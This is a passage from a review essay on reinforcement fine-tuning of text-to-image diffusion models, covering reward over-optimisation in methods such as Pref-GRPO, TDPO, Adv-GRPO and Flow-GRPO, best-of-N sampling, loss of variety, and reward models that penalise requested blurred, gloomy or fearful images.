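In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang and colleagues attribute part of the problem to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma_r$, which inflates trivial differences in score, an effect they call "illusory advantage". Reward models often give very similar scores to images from the same prompt, so $\sigma_r$ is small. Because the update for a prompt grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_r$, a slight bias in the reward model can then determine what the image model learns.

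Here is an invented group of four equally good images, one of which has stronger colours. The scores are roughly on the HPS scale. The last two columns show the alternative that Wang and colleagues propose, in which an image's reward is its win rate in comparisons with the other images.

| Image | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage from score | Win rate | Advantage from win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
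| Strong colours | 0.290 | +0.0075 | +1.71 | 100% | +1.34 |
| Natural colours | 0.281 | −0.0015 | −0.34 | 67% | +0.45 |
| Natural colours | 0.280 | −0.0025 | −0.57 | 33% | −0.45 |
| Natural colours | 0.279 | −0.0035 | −0.80 | 0% | −1.34 |

The standard deviation is about 0.0044, so dividing by it multiplies every difference by about 230. On a prompt where some images failed badly and the standard deviation was 0.05, it would multiply them by only 20. Training therefore pushes the model strongly towards the colourful image, although it is no better than the others, and makes the three natural ones less likely.

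Wang and colleagues saw this kind of drift when they fine-tuned FLUX.1-dev with Flow-GRPO, using 5,000 training prompts and eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising, but around step 160 the images began to collapse into severe over-saturation. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style. HPSv2 gave more tightly clustered scores within each group of eight images, so its earlier collapse fits the explanation.

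Their remedy uses a vision-language model called UnifiedReward-Think to compare every pair of images in a group. GRPO uses each image's win rate in place of its score. Making the 28 comparisons needed for a group of eight raised the time spent on rewards from three seconds per training step to seven.

The table compares the resulting models on three tests of prompt-following and three automatic measures of appeal. None of the appeal measures served as a reward.

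| Training of FLUX.1-dev | UniGenBench | GenEval | T2I-CompBench | PickScore | ImageReward | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 61.3 | 62.9 | 48.2 | 22.42 | 1.27 | 6.13 |
| HPSv2 scores | 58.8 | 59.3 | 46.8 | 22.62 | 1.34 | 6.20 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.6 | 67.3 | 50.2 | 22.88 | 1.38 | 6.31 |
| Pref-GRPO | 69.5 | 70.5 | 51.9 | 23.02 | 1.44 | 6.52 |

The HPSv2 model is a clear example of what the sceptics describe. Its scores rose on all three measures of appeal but fell on all three tests of prompt-following. Its counting accuracy on GenEval dropped from 72% to 63%. Someone who checked this model only with other preference scores would have concluded that training had worked.

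The UnifiedReward model is harder for the sceptics to explain because it exploited its reward and still improved in other respects. Its images grew darker, but it beat the base model on all six measures, including GenEval and T2I-CompBench, whose prompts differ from the training prompts.

Pref-GRPO scored highest on every measure, and Wang and colleagues report no similar drift in its images. It still scored 67.9 on UniGenBench and 70.1 on GenEval when they reversed 10% of the comparisons at random. They argue that win rates prevent the inflation because they are more spread out than scores. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO divides win rates, like scores, by their standard deviation, so the advantages have the same overall spread in either case. If the scores in the example had been evenly spaced, the two columns of advantages would have been identical.

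Win rates do limit how strongly one garish image with an unusually high score can influence training. With raw scores, such an image in a group of eight can have an advantage of up to 2.65, but the image with the highest win rate gets only 1.53 if the others rank in a clear order below it.

The better reward model probably matters more than the switch to win rates. When Wang and colleagues converted ordinary UnifiedReward scores into win rates, without using UnifiedReward-Think, the drift toward dark images visibly decreased, but UniGenBench rose only from 63.6 to 64.3 and GenEval from 67.3 to 68.1. The full method, which uses UnifiedReward-Think, adds another five points on UniGenBench and more than two on GenEval. Most of the measured improvement therefore came from replacing the reward model, which supports the sceptics' view that the quality of the reward is the main problem.

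### Other reward models and new prompts

Those experiments compare models after a fixed amount of training, so one model may look less damaged because it has learned less. In *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by comparing models that had reached the same training reward. They trained Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the aesthetic score, using the same 45 animals as the DDPO experiments, and then scored the images with reward models not used in training.

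They applied this test to DDPO, AlignProp and their own method, temporal diffusion policy optimisation (TDPO). Where DDPO gives every denoising step the same reward, TDPO trains a small network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the unfinished image at each step. The reward for a step is the final score minus this prediction:

$$\mathcal T(x_t,c)=R(x_0,c)-\mathcal R_\phi(x_t,c)$$

A denoising step gets credit only to the extent that the image turns out better than the critic predicted. Training updates the model's weights after every step, using the whole batch of images.

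An extended version, TDPO-R, periodically resets the active parts of the critic. Zhang and colleagues expected resetting the inactive parts to help, as it had in other reinforcement learning, but it made over-optimisation worse. They suggest that the active parts retain what the critic learned early in training, while the inactive parts keep it from fitting the reward too closely.

At the same aesthetic score, TDPO's images scored higher on the other reward models than those from DDPO or AlignProp. The same was true for eight new animals, including a snail, a lobster and a jellyfish, and for four prompts about colour, number, combination and location, such as "four wolves in the park". The training method thus affected how much of the gain also appeared in other reward models' scores, even on prompts not used in training.

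The sample images suggest that the older methods went wrong by repeating the same look across prompts. At an aesthetic score of about 7, AlignProp drew everything in one painting style. DDPO produced photographs with similar sunlight and grassy backgrounds, even when the prompt was "shark" or "fish". This repetition may account for part of the aesthetic gain that both methods kept on new animals in the earlier tests.

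The evidence on new prompts is limited. Zhang and colleagues tested only 12, presented the results as curves, and used only other reward models as outside judges.

### When people compare the images

In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) give the clearest case of models that have almost identical benchmark scores but that people rate very differently. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 with Flow-GRPO and with their own method, Adv-GRPO, using either PickScore or the accuracy of text in the images as the reward.

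| Reward and measure | Base model | Flow-GRPO | Adv-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.70 | 22.82 | 22.78 |
| Text accuracy | 0.58 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Twelve expert annotators then compared pairs of images for 100 prompts in each setting, with three annotators for each pair. Adv-GRPO won 70% of the comparisons with Flow-GRPO on image quality when both had trained on PickScore. When both had trained on text accuracy, it won 85.3% of the comparisons on beauty. Neither difference appeared in the automatic scores.

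The comparison between Flow-GRPO and the base model matters more for the sceptics' case. People rated Flow-GRPO's images lower in quality than the base model's after training on PickScore, and lower in both quality and beauty after training on text accuracy. PickScore is supposed to predict which image people prefer, yet training on it visibly reduced image quality.

Adv-GRPO is designed to correct the reward model while the image model trains, using reference images from Qwen-Image, a stronger model. Whenever the image model's average PickScore rises above that of the references, Adv-GRPO treats this as a sign of reward hacking and updates PickScore to rate the references higher and the new images lower. The reward model therefore keeps learning from the image model's current output. The text reward follows a fixed rule and can't be updated this way, so Adv-GRPO adds a second reward for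 similarity to the reference image.

Adv-GRPO can also learn from a stronger model's pictures, which it uses as reference images. Flow-GRPO doesn't have this advantage, so its losses to Adv-GRPO can't all count as evidence of reward hacking. Its losses to its own base model don't have this problem, but the team that developed Adv-GRPO trained the Flow-GRPO models. The Flow-GRPO models in the main comparison also appear to have been trained without a KL penalty, so they may be an unusually bad case.

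By contrast, human raters in Prabhudesai and colleagues' study clearly preferred images from a model trained with AlignProp on HPSv2 to the base model's. The sceptics' claim therefore can't hold for every model trained on a preference reward. The outcome probably depends on how good the base model was and how far the training went.

When the reward was text accuracy, people also preferred Adv-GRPO's images to the base model's for prompt-following in 77.6% of comparisons. In the PickScore experiment, the training and test prompts came from the same dataset, so the gap between the score and people's judgement appeared without any real shift in the prompts.

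## The case that fine-tuning makes rare successes frequent

A base model that puts a cup to the left of a dog in one image out of ten can already draw that picture. According to the last of the four views, reward fine-tuning mostly turns such occasional successes into regular ones. If so, the best of enough images from the base model should be as good as a single image from the fine-tuned one.

The ideal result of training with a KL penalty fits this view. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct image and 0 for a wrong one, and the base model succeeds on a prompt with probability $q$. Training then makes every correct image more frequent, relative to the wrong ones, by the same factor $e^{1/\alpha}$. The fine-tuned model's success rate $p$ follows from

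$$\frac{p}{1-p}=e^{1/\alpha}\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If fine-tuning multiplies the odds of success by six, a success rate of 50% rises to 86%, 5% rises to 24%, 0.1% rises only to 0.6%, and zero stays at zero.

### Success over several attempts

Pass@N, the probability that at least one of $N$ images is correct, is the usual measure of what a model can do at all. If each image succeeds independently with probability $q$, pass@N is $1-(1-q)^N$.

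| Success rate of one image | 4 images | 16 images | 128 images | 1,024 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 59% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 56% | over 99% | 100% |
| 0.3% | 1% | 5% | 32% | 95% |

A user also has to find the correct image. In best-of-N, a selection program scores the $N$ images and keeps the highest-scoring one, which may be wrong even when a correct one is among them. Suppose a base model produces four images for a prompt, and the only correct one gets the second-highest score. The table shows how often best-of-N succeeds when it chooses from a random subset of the four.

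| Images drawn | This selector | Perfect selector |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% |
| 2 | 33% | 50% |
| 3 | 25% | 75% |
| 4 | 0% | 100% |

Drawing more images always helps a perfect selector but can hurt a real one, because a larger set is more likely to include a wrong image that the selector prefers.

### How many base images equal one fine-tuned image

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) measured this trade-off for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and its public Flow-GRPO version, which was trained on the GenEval reward. The test used 398 prompts in GenEval's wording that the fine-tuned model had not trained on. Of these, 258 combined familiar COCO objects in harder ways, such as two kinds of object, each with a count, or three objects, each with a colour. The other 140 used everyday objects outside COCO, which the reward can't recognise, as in "a photo of a crown right of a sunflower".

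An image counted as correct only if two automatic judges accepted it. One was a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, that answered separate questions about each prompt. The other applied GenEval's rules to boxes from OWLv2, an object detector not used in the training. The practical selector was a different vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, which answered one yes-or-no question about whether the image showed the prompt. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar fixed the selector, the budget of 16 images and a single main test in a time-stamped plan, though the plan was in a private repository, not a public registry.

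| | Known objects | New objects | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base image | 27.2% | 67.1% | 41.2% |
| One fine-tuned image | 54.6% | 92.8% | 68.0% |
| Best of 16 base images, practical selector | 46.0% | 82.3% | 58.8% |
| Best of 16 base images, perfect selector | 67.0% | 91.4% | 75.6% |
| Base images needed to equal one fine-tuned image, perfect selector | 6.3 | 22.4 | 7.5 |

With a perfect selector, it takes about 7.5 base images to match the success rate of one fine-tuned image (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The higher figure for new objects doesn't mean that fine-tuning helped more there, because one fine-tuned image is already correct for 93% of those prompts. To match that, the base model has to solve nearly all of them, including a few that it finds hard. Fine-tuning raised the success rate by about 26 points on the new objects and 27 on the known ones, which also supports the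 more favourable view that the gains carry over. But the two sets contain different kinds of requests, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of new objects.

In the main test, the image that the practical selector picked from 16 base images scored 9.3 points lower than a single fine-tuned image. Going from 16 to 32 images raised the base model's score by only 1.5 points. Selection was the main difficulty across all prompts. The 16 images included a correct one for 75.6% of the prompts, but the selector picked a correct one for only 58.8%.

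The gap was smaller when people judged the images. In a first check, which Bhatnagar added after seeing the main result, people accepted 70.4% of the selected base images and 75.9% of the fine-tuned images, a gap of 5.5 points. In a second check, planned before its images were drawn, the gap was 6.5 points. Using a selector with almost five times as many parameters reduced that gap to 2.3 points. Part of this improvement may be luck, since the larger selector was less than one point better when the automatic judges' results were averaged over all possible sets of 16 images.

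Best-of-16 also uses about 16 times as much computation per prompt. Bhatnagar estimates that the computation saved by fine-tuning instead would offset every 1,000 GPU-hours of training after about 134,000 prompts.

### Requests for a position

These averages combine two very different results. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. The table gives the difference in points, as judged by people, between the chosen base image and one fine-tuned image. A negative number means the fine-tuned model did better.

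| What chooses the base image | Prompts without a position | Prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|
| Practical selector, 16 images, first check | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| Practical selector, 16 images, second check | +1.6 | −39.2 |
| Larger selector, 16 images | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| The two automatic judges, 8 images | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| The two automatic judges, 32 images | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| A person, 8 images | +10.0 | −40.5 |

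For prompts that don't specify a position, the base model matches the fine-tuned model when it can generate several images, whichever way the image is chosen. A person looking through the base model's images in order found a correct one among the first three for 76.2% of these prompts, while a single image from the fine-tuned model was correct for 75.9%. For prompts that specify a position, a person found a correct image among the base model's eight for only 52% of them, compared with 92% for a single image from the fine-tuned model. The fine-tuned model leads on these prompts even though the procedure probably favoured the base model somewhat, since a lenient labeller had up to eight chances to accept one of the base model's images and only one chance to accept the fine-tuned model's.

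The result on position prompts is a problem for the simplest form of this view. People accepted 26.6% of single base images on these prompts. If the base model had that success rate on every position prompt, a set of eight images would include a correct one about 92% of the time. The actual figure was 52%, so the base model's successes were concentrated on some prompts, and it almost never got the layout right on many others. The fine-tuned model got most of those right too.

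Training may have concentrated on this weakness, since position prompts made up the largest share of Flow-GRPO's training set. The pattern reverses on prompts that ask for specific numbers of two kinds of object, such as "four handbags and four bowls". The training prompts never asked the model to count more than one kind at a time. Automatic judges rated one fine-tuned image correct for 16% of these prompts, one base image for 10%, and the best of 16 base images for 35%. People also put best-of-16 about 18 points ahead. On these prompts, fine-tuning helped less than generating a second base image and choosing between the two with a good selector would have.

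### Prompts that only one model solves

The base model may be unable to solve some prompts at all. Bhatnagar looked for such prompts by generating 32 images per prompt with each model, and 128 for prompts that were hard for either model. People then checked the apparent differences. Both models solved 362 prompts and neither solved 13. Only the fine-tuned model solved another 20. Only the base model solved another three, or five after the labellers agreed on clearer rules for ambiguous colours and counts.

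The base model then got 1,024 attempts at each of the 20 prompts and solved ten of them, including all three with new objects. Eight of the ten unsolved prompts combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a photo of a green laptop left of a pink pizza". The base model may be capable of solving even these ten, since a model that succeeds once in 1,000 images would fail 1,024 times in a row about 36% of the time. Some successes may also have been missed, because people checked only the images that the automatic judges had accepted, and those judges reject some correct ones. Still, a user is very unlikely to see a picture that turns up once in 1,000 attempts.

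Bhatnagar also tested whether fine-tuning had multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, as the formula for the ideal result predicts. On average the odds rose about sixfold, but they rose more where the base model was weaker, and random variation between images could not explain most of the differences between prompts. A uniform sixfold increase would have given the fine-tuned model a success rate of 61.5%, not 68.0%, although the estimation method accounts for part of the gap. Real training also departs from the ideal; for instance, Flow-GRPO's reward gives partial credit. The fine-tuned model's success on a prompt therefore depends on the base model's, but not through a single factor that applies to every prompt.

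Most of the improvement seems to come from the early denoising steps. In a further experiment on 33 prompts with large gains, Bhatnagar let the fine-tuned model take the first eight of the 40 steps and the base model take the rest. This kept 89% of the gain, while the reverse order kept only 30%. The early steps set the layout, so the base model can apparently finish these pictures once another model has arranged the objects. This fits the idea that fine-tuning steers existing abilities, though the prompts were chosen for their large gains.

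### Why the automatic judges disagree

On the images from the first human check, the gap measured with the detector judge was almost twice the gap people saw, and there was no gap with the vision-language judge. The last two columns below give the share of images each judge accepted, first for best-of-16 and then for the fine-tuned model.

| Judge | Best of 16 correct | Fine-tuned image correct | Difference in points | Correct images accepted | Wrong images accepted |
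|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
| Vision-language model | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The vision-language judge accepted too many of the selected base images. The selector, also a vision-language model, had picked each one from 16 candidates, so when it picked a wrong image, the flaw tended to be one that such models overlook. Wrongly accepted images added about 10 points to the best-of-16 score but only 4.5 to the fine-tuned model's, which was enough to hide the gap between them. A judge from another model family and a judge four times as large were lenient in the same way.

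The detector judge made the opposite mistake and rejected more of the base model's correct images than the fine-tuned model's. Its colour check caused about 70% of this difference. That check used the same colour classifier as the GenEval reward, but much of the bias remained when Bhatnagar substituted a classifier trained elsewhere. The fine-tuned model may therefore have learned to draw colours that are easily identified by this kind of check in general, not only by the reward's classifier. Larger objects can't explain the difference, because the fine-tuned model's objects were smaller on average.

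The GenEval reward was even more uneven. On the known-object prompts in the first check, it accepted 86% of the fine-tuned model's correct images but only 62% of the correct best-of-16 images. This directly supports the sceptics' claim that part of a GenEval gain comes from the detector. But the human judgments limit that claim, because they also showed a large improvement. People accepted 58.0% of single base images and 79.1% of single fine-tuned images, a gain of 21 points, compared with about 27 points according to the two automatic judges. Liu and colleagues had no human labels for their transfer tests of Flow-GRPO, so Bhatnagar's figures are the better guide to how much of such a gain is real.

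### When both models draw many images

Bhatnagar's main test gives the base model many attempts and the fine-tuned model one. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, gave each model up to 128 attempts. They tested versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on GenEval on the prompts of GenEval 2, which combine more elements. They selected images by the benchmark's own prompt score (from 0 to 1), which corresponds to Bhatnagar's perfect selector.

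GRPO-Guard in the table is a variant of Flow-GRPO intended to limit over-optimisation, and QUPO is the training method that Wang and Ying propose.

| Images per prompt | Base model | Flow-GRPO | GRPO-Guard | QUPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| 8 | 0.419 | 0.441 | 0.428 | 0.462 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 | 0.488 | 0.533 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 | 0.545 | 0.596 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.644 | 0.700 |

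The base model overtook GRPO-Guard by the time each had generated 16 images, and Flow-GRPO by 32. The same happened with two other training methods, and with BAGEL, a model that handles both language and images. On the most complex prompts, fine-tuning barely changed the score of a single image, and all four methods scored below the base model at 128 images.

Wang and Ying explain this by looking at each model's whole range of scores on a prompt, from its worst images to its best. If $\Delta Q(u)$ is the fine-tuned model's lead at position $u$ in that range, where 0 is the worst image and 1 the best, its lead in best-of-N is

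$$A_N=\int_0^1 \Delta Q(u)\,N u^{N-1}\,du$$

With one image, every part of the range has equal weight. With 16 images, the top 4% of the range has half the weight, and with 128 images, the top 0.5% does. A model that improves its typical images but loses some of its best ones can therefore look better or worse depending on the number of images, $N$. On GenEval 2, the fine-tuned models scored below the base model at the very top of the range.

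The reversal didn't occur on every task. Models fine-tuned on text rendering stayed ahead on harder text prompts, though their lead shrank. Those fine-tuned on PickScore kept a roughly constant lead under HPSv2 on new prompts. The sceptics' view seems to explain this second result better than rare successes becoming frequent, because a change of style that raises preference-model scores would do so for ordinary and exceptional images alike.

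The fine-tuned model's lead also shrinks in Bhatnagar's results, but it doesn't reverse. With a perfect selector, the lead fell from 26.8 points with one image each to 11.8 points with 32, and on the hard prompts it was still 14.1 points with 128. This may be because Bhatnagar kept GenEval's wording, while GenEval 2's prompts differ more from the training prompts, so fine-tuning may help less on them.

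The scoring may also contribute to the reversal. On GenEval 2, Wang and Ying used vision-language models as judges, without human labels. Selecting the highest of 128 scores also favors images that the judge overrates. They repeated the test using one model to select images and another to judge them, and the reversal remained. But Bhatnagar found that vision-language judges from different families share some blind spots, so a separate judge only partly addresses this concern. Having people check the selected images would settle the question.

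QUPO rewards an image for how much it raises the expected best score in random subsets of up to 16 images from its group, rather than for how its score compares with the group's average. In the table, it scores higher than the base model at every number of images. When Wang and Ying reduced the subset size to one, which restores the usual objective of raising the average score, the reversal returned. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't have to lose the base model's best images. However, QUPO mostly preserved those images without improving on them. With 128 images on a second benchmark, ConceptMix, it scored 0.856 and the base model scored 0.854.

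### The loss of variety

A model that puts more of its probability on high-scoring images has less left for everything else. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that this loss of variety results from the training objective, not just from a bad reward. The Dirac delta in the title is a distribution with all its probability at a single point. The ideal fine-tuned model approaches this distribution as the KL penalty approaches zero, provided that a single image has the highest reward.

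An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. A base model draws three kinds of image equally often, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8.

| Strength of the KL penalty, $\alpha$ | Reward 1.0 | Reward 0.9 | Reward 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 33% | 30% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 0.7% | under 0.01% |

In GRPO, the reward and the KL penalty both act only on images that the current model generates. Once the model stops drawing a certain kind of picture, neither provides a signal to bring it back. The penalty can therefore fail to preserve variety in practice, even if it would in theory. Liu, Li and colleagues tracked the images' features during GRPO training and found that the region those features covered shrank steadily.

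The first part of the argument applies less well to a reward that only distinguishes correct from wrong. All correct images then tie for the highest reward, and the ideal model would stop producing wrong images but produce the correct ones in the same proportions as the base model did, preserving their variety.

Bhatnagar's measurements show that real training loses some of that variety too. With 32 images per prompt, the Vendi score, which estimates how many clearly different images a set contains, was 4.3 for the base model and 3.1 for the fine-tuned one. The base model scored 4.9 at its default guidance setting, from which training had started. Among sets of eight correct images, the score fell from 2.6 to 2.2. This loss is moderate, far from a collapse to one picture, and the model had trained with a KL penalty. It still matters to someone who wants several different pictures to choose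 from, and it makes each extra image from the fine-tuned model less useful.

Liu, Li and colleagues propose a method called DRIFT to limit the loss of variety. It generates twice as many images as it needs and trains on a group of similar ones, leaving out those with extreme rewards, which would sharpen the distribution too quickly. It also adds random noise to the encoded prompt, mostly in the early denoising steps, and gives images a bonus for differing from the others in their group. They report between 4% and 81% more variety than competing methods at the same reward, so the benefit must depend heavily on the task and the comparison. They also claim that the bonus does not change which model is best. But over a full denoising run it reduces to a reward for how different the finished image is, which would seem to change what training favours and may be why the bonus helps.

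## Requests for styles and moods the reward disfavours

Some users want a blurred photograph, a dim room, clashing colours or a frightened face. Preference models often give such pictures low scores, so an image model trained on those scores may have learned to avoid them even when users ask for them.

If fine-tuning improves prompt-following in general, the fine-tuned model should follow requests for disfavoured styles and moods at least as well as its base model. If the gains depend on the training prompts, they should mostly disappear here, and the two models should perform about equally. Sceptics about the rewards expect the fine-tuned model to do worse, because it has learned to make every picture attractive.

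If fine-tuning works by making rare successes frequent, it could also suppress styles that the base model usually gets right. Suppose a base model asked for a gloomy street draws one in 80% of images and a cheerful street in the rest, and the reward model scores the cheerful ones half a point higher despite the prompt. By the formula for the ideal result of training with a KL penalty, the gloomy share would fall to 60% with $\alpha=0.5$ and to less than 3% with $\alpha=0.1$.

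### A test with deliberately unattractive pictures

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested such requests directly in *Position*. They had a large vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-235B, rewrite 300 COCO captions to ask for qualities that people usually dislike. The qualities came from VisionReward, a dataset in which people rated images separately on lighting, colour, detail and other dimensions. The researchers chose 12 of these dimensions, drew two to four at random for each caption, and gave Qwen the descriptions of a bad rating on each. Each image model then produced one image from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt.

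HPSv3, the third version of the Human Preference Score, scored both images against the original caption. A large drop from the first image to the second suggests that the image model made the picture less attractive, as the prompt required. A smaller Qwen model, fine-tuned on the VisionReward ratings, rated both images only on the dimensions chosen for that prompt. Finally, the large Qwen model selected the image that better fitted the rewritten prompt. Its choices agreed well with people's (Cohen's kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

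The first column of scores below is calculated from the published ones, so rounding can shift it by 0.01.

| Model | HPSv3, original caption | HPSv3, unattractive prompt | Change in HPSv3 | Change on the chosen dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base) | 12.24 | 9.07 | −3.17 | −1.09 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | 13.89 | 12.78 | −1.11 | −0.67 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Pref-GRPO | 12.98 | 10.21 | −2.77 | −1.03 |
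| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (base) | 11.71 | 6.54 | −5.18 | −1.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO on PickScore | 13.46 | 10.68 | −2.78 | −1.12 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Flow-GRPO on GenEval | 11.48 | 6.55 | −4.93 | −1.26 |

The model trained with DanceGRPO, a method closely related to Flow-GRPO, failed most clearly. When prompts asked for unattractive images, its HPSv3 score dropped only about a third as far as the base model's, and its images still scored higher than the base model's images for the ordinary captions. For about 64% of the prompts, the image that was supposed to be unattractive fitted the request no better than the model's ordinary image did. The training reward combined HPSv2.1 with a CLIP score for faithfulness to the prompt, but this evidently wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

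The GenEval version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, by contrast, barely differs from its base model. Its reward doesn't depend on whether the picture is attractive. Reinforcement learning itself therefore doesn't seem to stop a model from following these requests. The harm appears when the reward favours attractive pictures, as the sceptics would expect.

The PickScore version is harder to classify. Its HPSv3 score dropped about half as far as the base model's, but its success rate, as judged by the large Qwen model, was not significantly lower ($p=0.57$). A success only requires the second image to fit the request slightly better than the first, so the PickScore version seems to move in the requested direction about as often as the base, but less far. On the chosen dimensions, it still moved 86% as far as the base. That is probably the fairer measure of how well it followed the prompt, because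 HPSv3 also responds to qualities that the prompt didn't ask the model to make worse.

Most of the paper's significance tests compare only the scores of the unattractive images, so a model that makes all its pictures somewhat prettier would fail them even if it responded fully to the request. For example, Guo and colleagues compare Stable Diffusion XL with Playground v2.5, a model tuned for beauty. Playground's HPSv3 score dropped slightly further (4.17 points against 4.04), but its unattractive images still scored higher because its ordinary ones scored so much higher. Its success rate was nevertheless significantly lower than Stable Diffusion XL's. Of the three models tuned mainly for general appeal, only the DanceGRPO one did worse than its base on every measure.

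The comparison may also understate the effect on FLUX.1-dev, which Guo and colleagues think had probably already been tuned for beauty. They also tested FLUX.1 Krea, which comes from a rawer version of the same model. The company Krea tuned it to its team's taste, partly to avoid the polished look typical of generated images. Its HPSv3 score dropped by 4.37 points, the most in the FLUX family. This suggests that a model can still follow such requests after preference training, although the different starting point makes this weak evidence.

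### How reward models score the requested picture

Guo and colleagues also gave several scorers the rewritten prompt and both images, and checked which image each scorer rated higher. They treated the large Qwen model's choice as the right answer and removed ties.

| Scorer | Chose the image that fitted the prompt | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L, no preference training | 97% | 0.89 |
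| CLIP-L, no preference training | 91% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | 85% | 0.71 |
| Human Preference Score, version 1 | 84% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | 76% | 0.71 |
| Human Preference Score, version 2.1 | 57% | 0.53 |
| Human Preference Score, version 3 | 38% | 0.39 |

The published figures imply that the unattractive image was the right answer in roughly nine pairs out of ten, so a scorer that always chose it would have got a high percentage. The last column allows for this imbalance. It gives the chance that a scorer favours the unattractive image more strongly in a pair where that image is right than in a pair where it is wrong, and 0.5 means the scorer does no better than chance at telling the two kinds of pair apart. The scorers rank almost the same on this measure as on the percentages, so the imbalance doesn't explain HPSv3's poor result.

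Several of the reward models started from CLIP or from BLIP, which also matches images with text. The untuned models do well, so the prompts can't be too complicated for scorers of this kind. Preference training seems to have made the reward models worse at the task. The three versions of the Human Preference Score also get steadily worse, although each was meant to predict people's preferences better than the last.

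Guo and colleagues blame the way HPSv3's developers collected their data. Annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and the developers trained only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' shared choice was above 95%. This discards the pairs people disagree about, where a taste for unusual pictures would show up. In addition, nearly 89% of the annotators were between 18 and 40. The explanation is plausible, but no experiment compares HPSv3 with a version trained on the discarded pairs.

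PickScore usually chose the right image, but training on it still made the image model's pictures harder to make ugly. One possible reason is that most training prompts don't ask for anything ugly, so the prettier image in a group usually wins. The model may then learn to make prettier images for other prompts too, because the same weights are used for all of them. If so, checking that the reward model handles unusual requests correctly would not be enough to rule out the problem.

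Generated pictures might be a poor test of deliberate ugliness, so Guo and colleagues repeated the comparison with 2,928 real photographs. These came from a dataset of professional photography sites, where blur, grain or harsh exposure is more likely to be intentional. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that mentioned the style and one that left it out. Z-Image-Turbo generated a clean picture from the caption without the style, and HPSv3 scored both the photograph and the generated picture against the caption that mentioned the style.

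HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur and 13.2 for the look of degraded film. Part of the gap could reflect a general difference between photographs and generated images. However, HPSv3's training data used real images as an upper bound on quality, so a general bias against photographs is less likely.

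Paintings scored little better. About 10,000 of them averaged 5.86, and Edvard Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23. The paintings' average would rank tenth out of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators, though the comparison is rough because the paintings and the generators had different prompts. The captions did describe the paintings, since BLIP's average match score was 0.996 with the right captions and 0.086 with shuffled ones.

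### Sad, angry and frightened faces

Guo and colleagues also tested reward models on emotion, which is harder to mistake for a technical fault than blur or bad lighting can be. They generated pictures of happy people and used an image editor to make the same people sad, angry or afraid while trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt described an angry person, HPSv3 gave the angry version the higher score in only 19% of cases. It scored the matching version higher in 32% of cases for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96% of cases for anger, 79% for fear and 95% for sadness.

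They then tested the image models with 30 neutral prompts, each in four versions that differed only in the emotion requested. A detector cropped the face from each image, and BLIP scored how well the face showed that emotion.

| Model | Happy | Sad | Angry | Fearful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (base) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| FLUX.1-dev, DanceGRPO | 0.61 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| FLUX.1-dev, Pref-GRPO | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
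| FLUX.1 Krea | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.80 |

The DanceGRPO version got better at happy faces and much worse at the other three emotions. It can still draw expressions on request, so a general loss of skill doesn't explain the result. When the emotion appeared only once in an otherwise neutral prompt, the model usually drew a neutral or even cheerful face. With 30 prompts per emotion and a single automatic judge, differences of a few hundredths mean little, but the drop from 0.51 to 0.27 for anger is large.

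HPSv2, the reward used to train this model, scored the correct face higher in 70% of the anger pairs, 64% of the fear pairs and 88% of the sadness pairs. A reward model can apparently be right most of the time and still contribute to a strong bias after training.

The Pref-GRPO version shows no such bias. Guo and colleagues attribute this to training that rewarded the model for following complex instructions. The two methods also differ in how they turn scores into advantages, so we can't tell which difference explains the result.

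### Whether a majority taste should override a request

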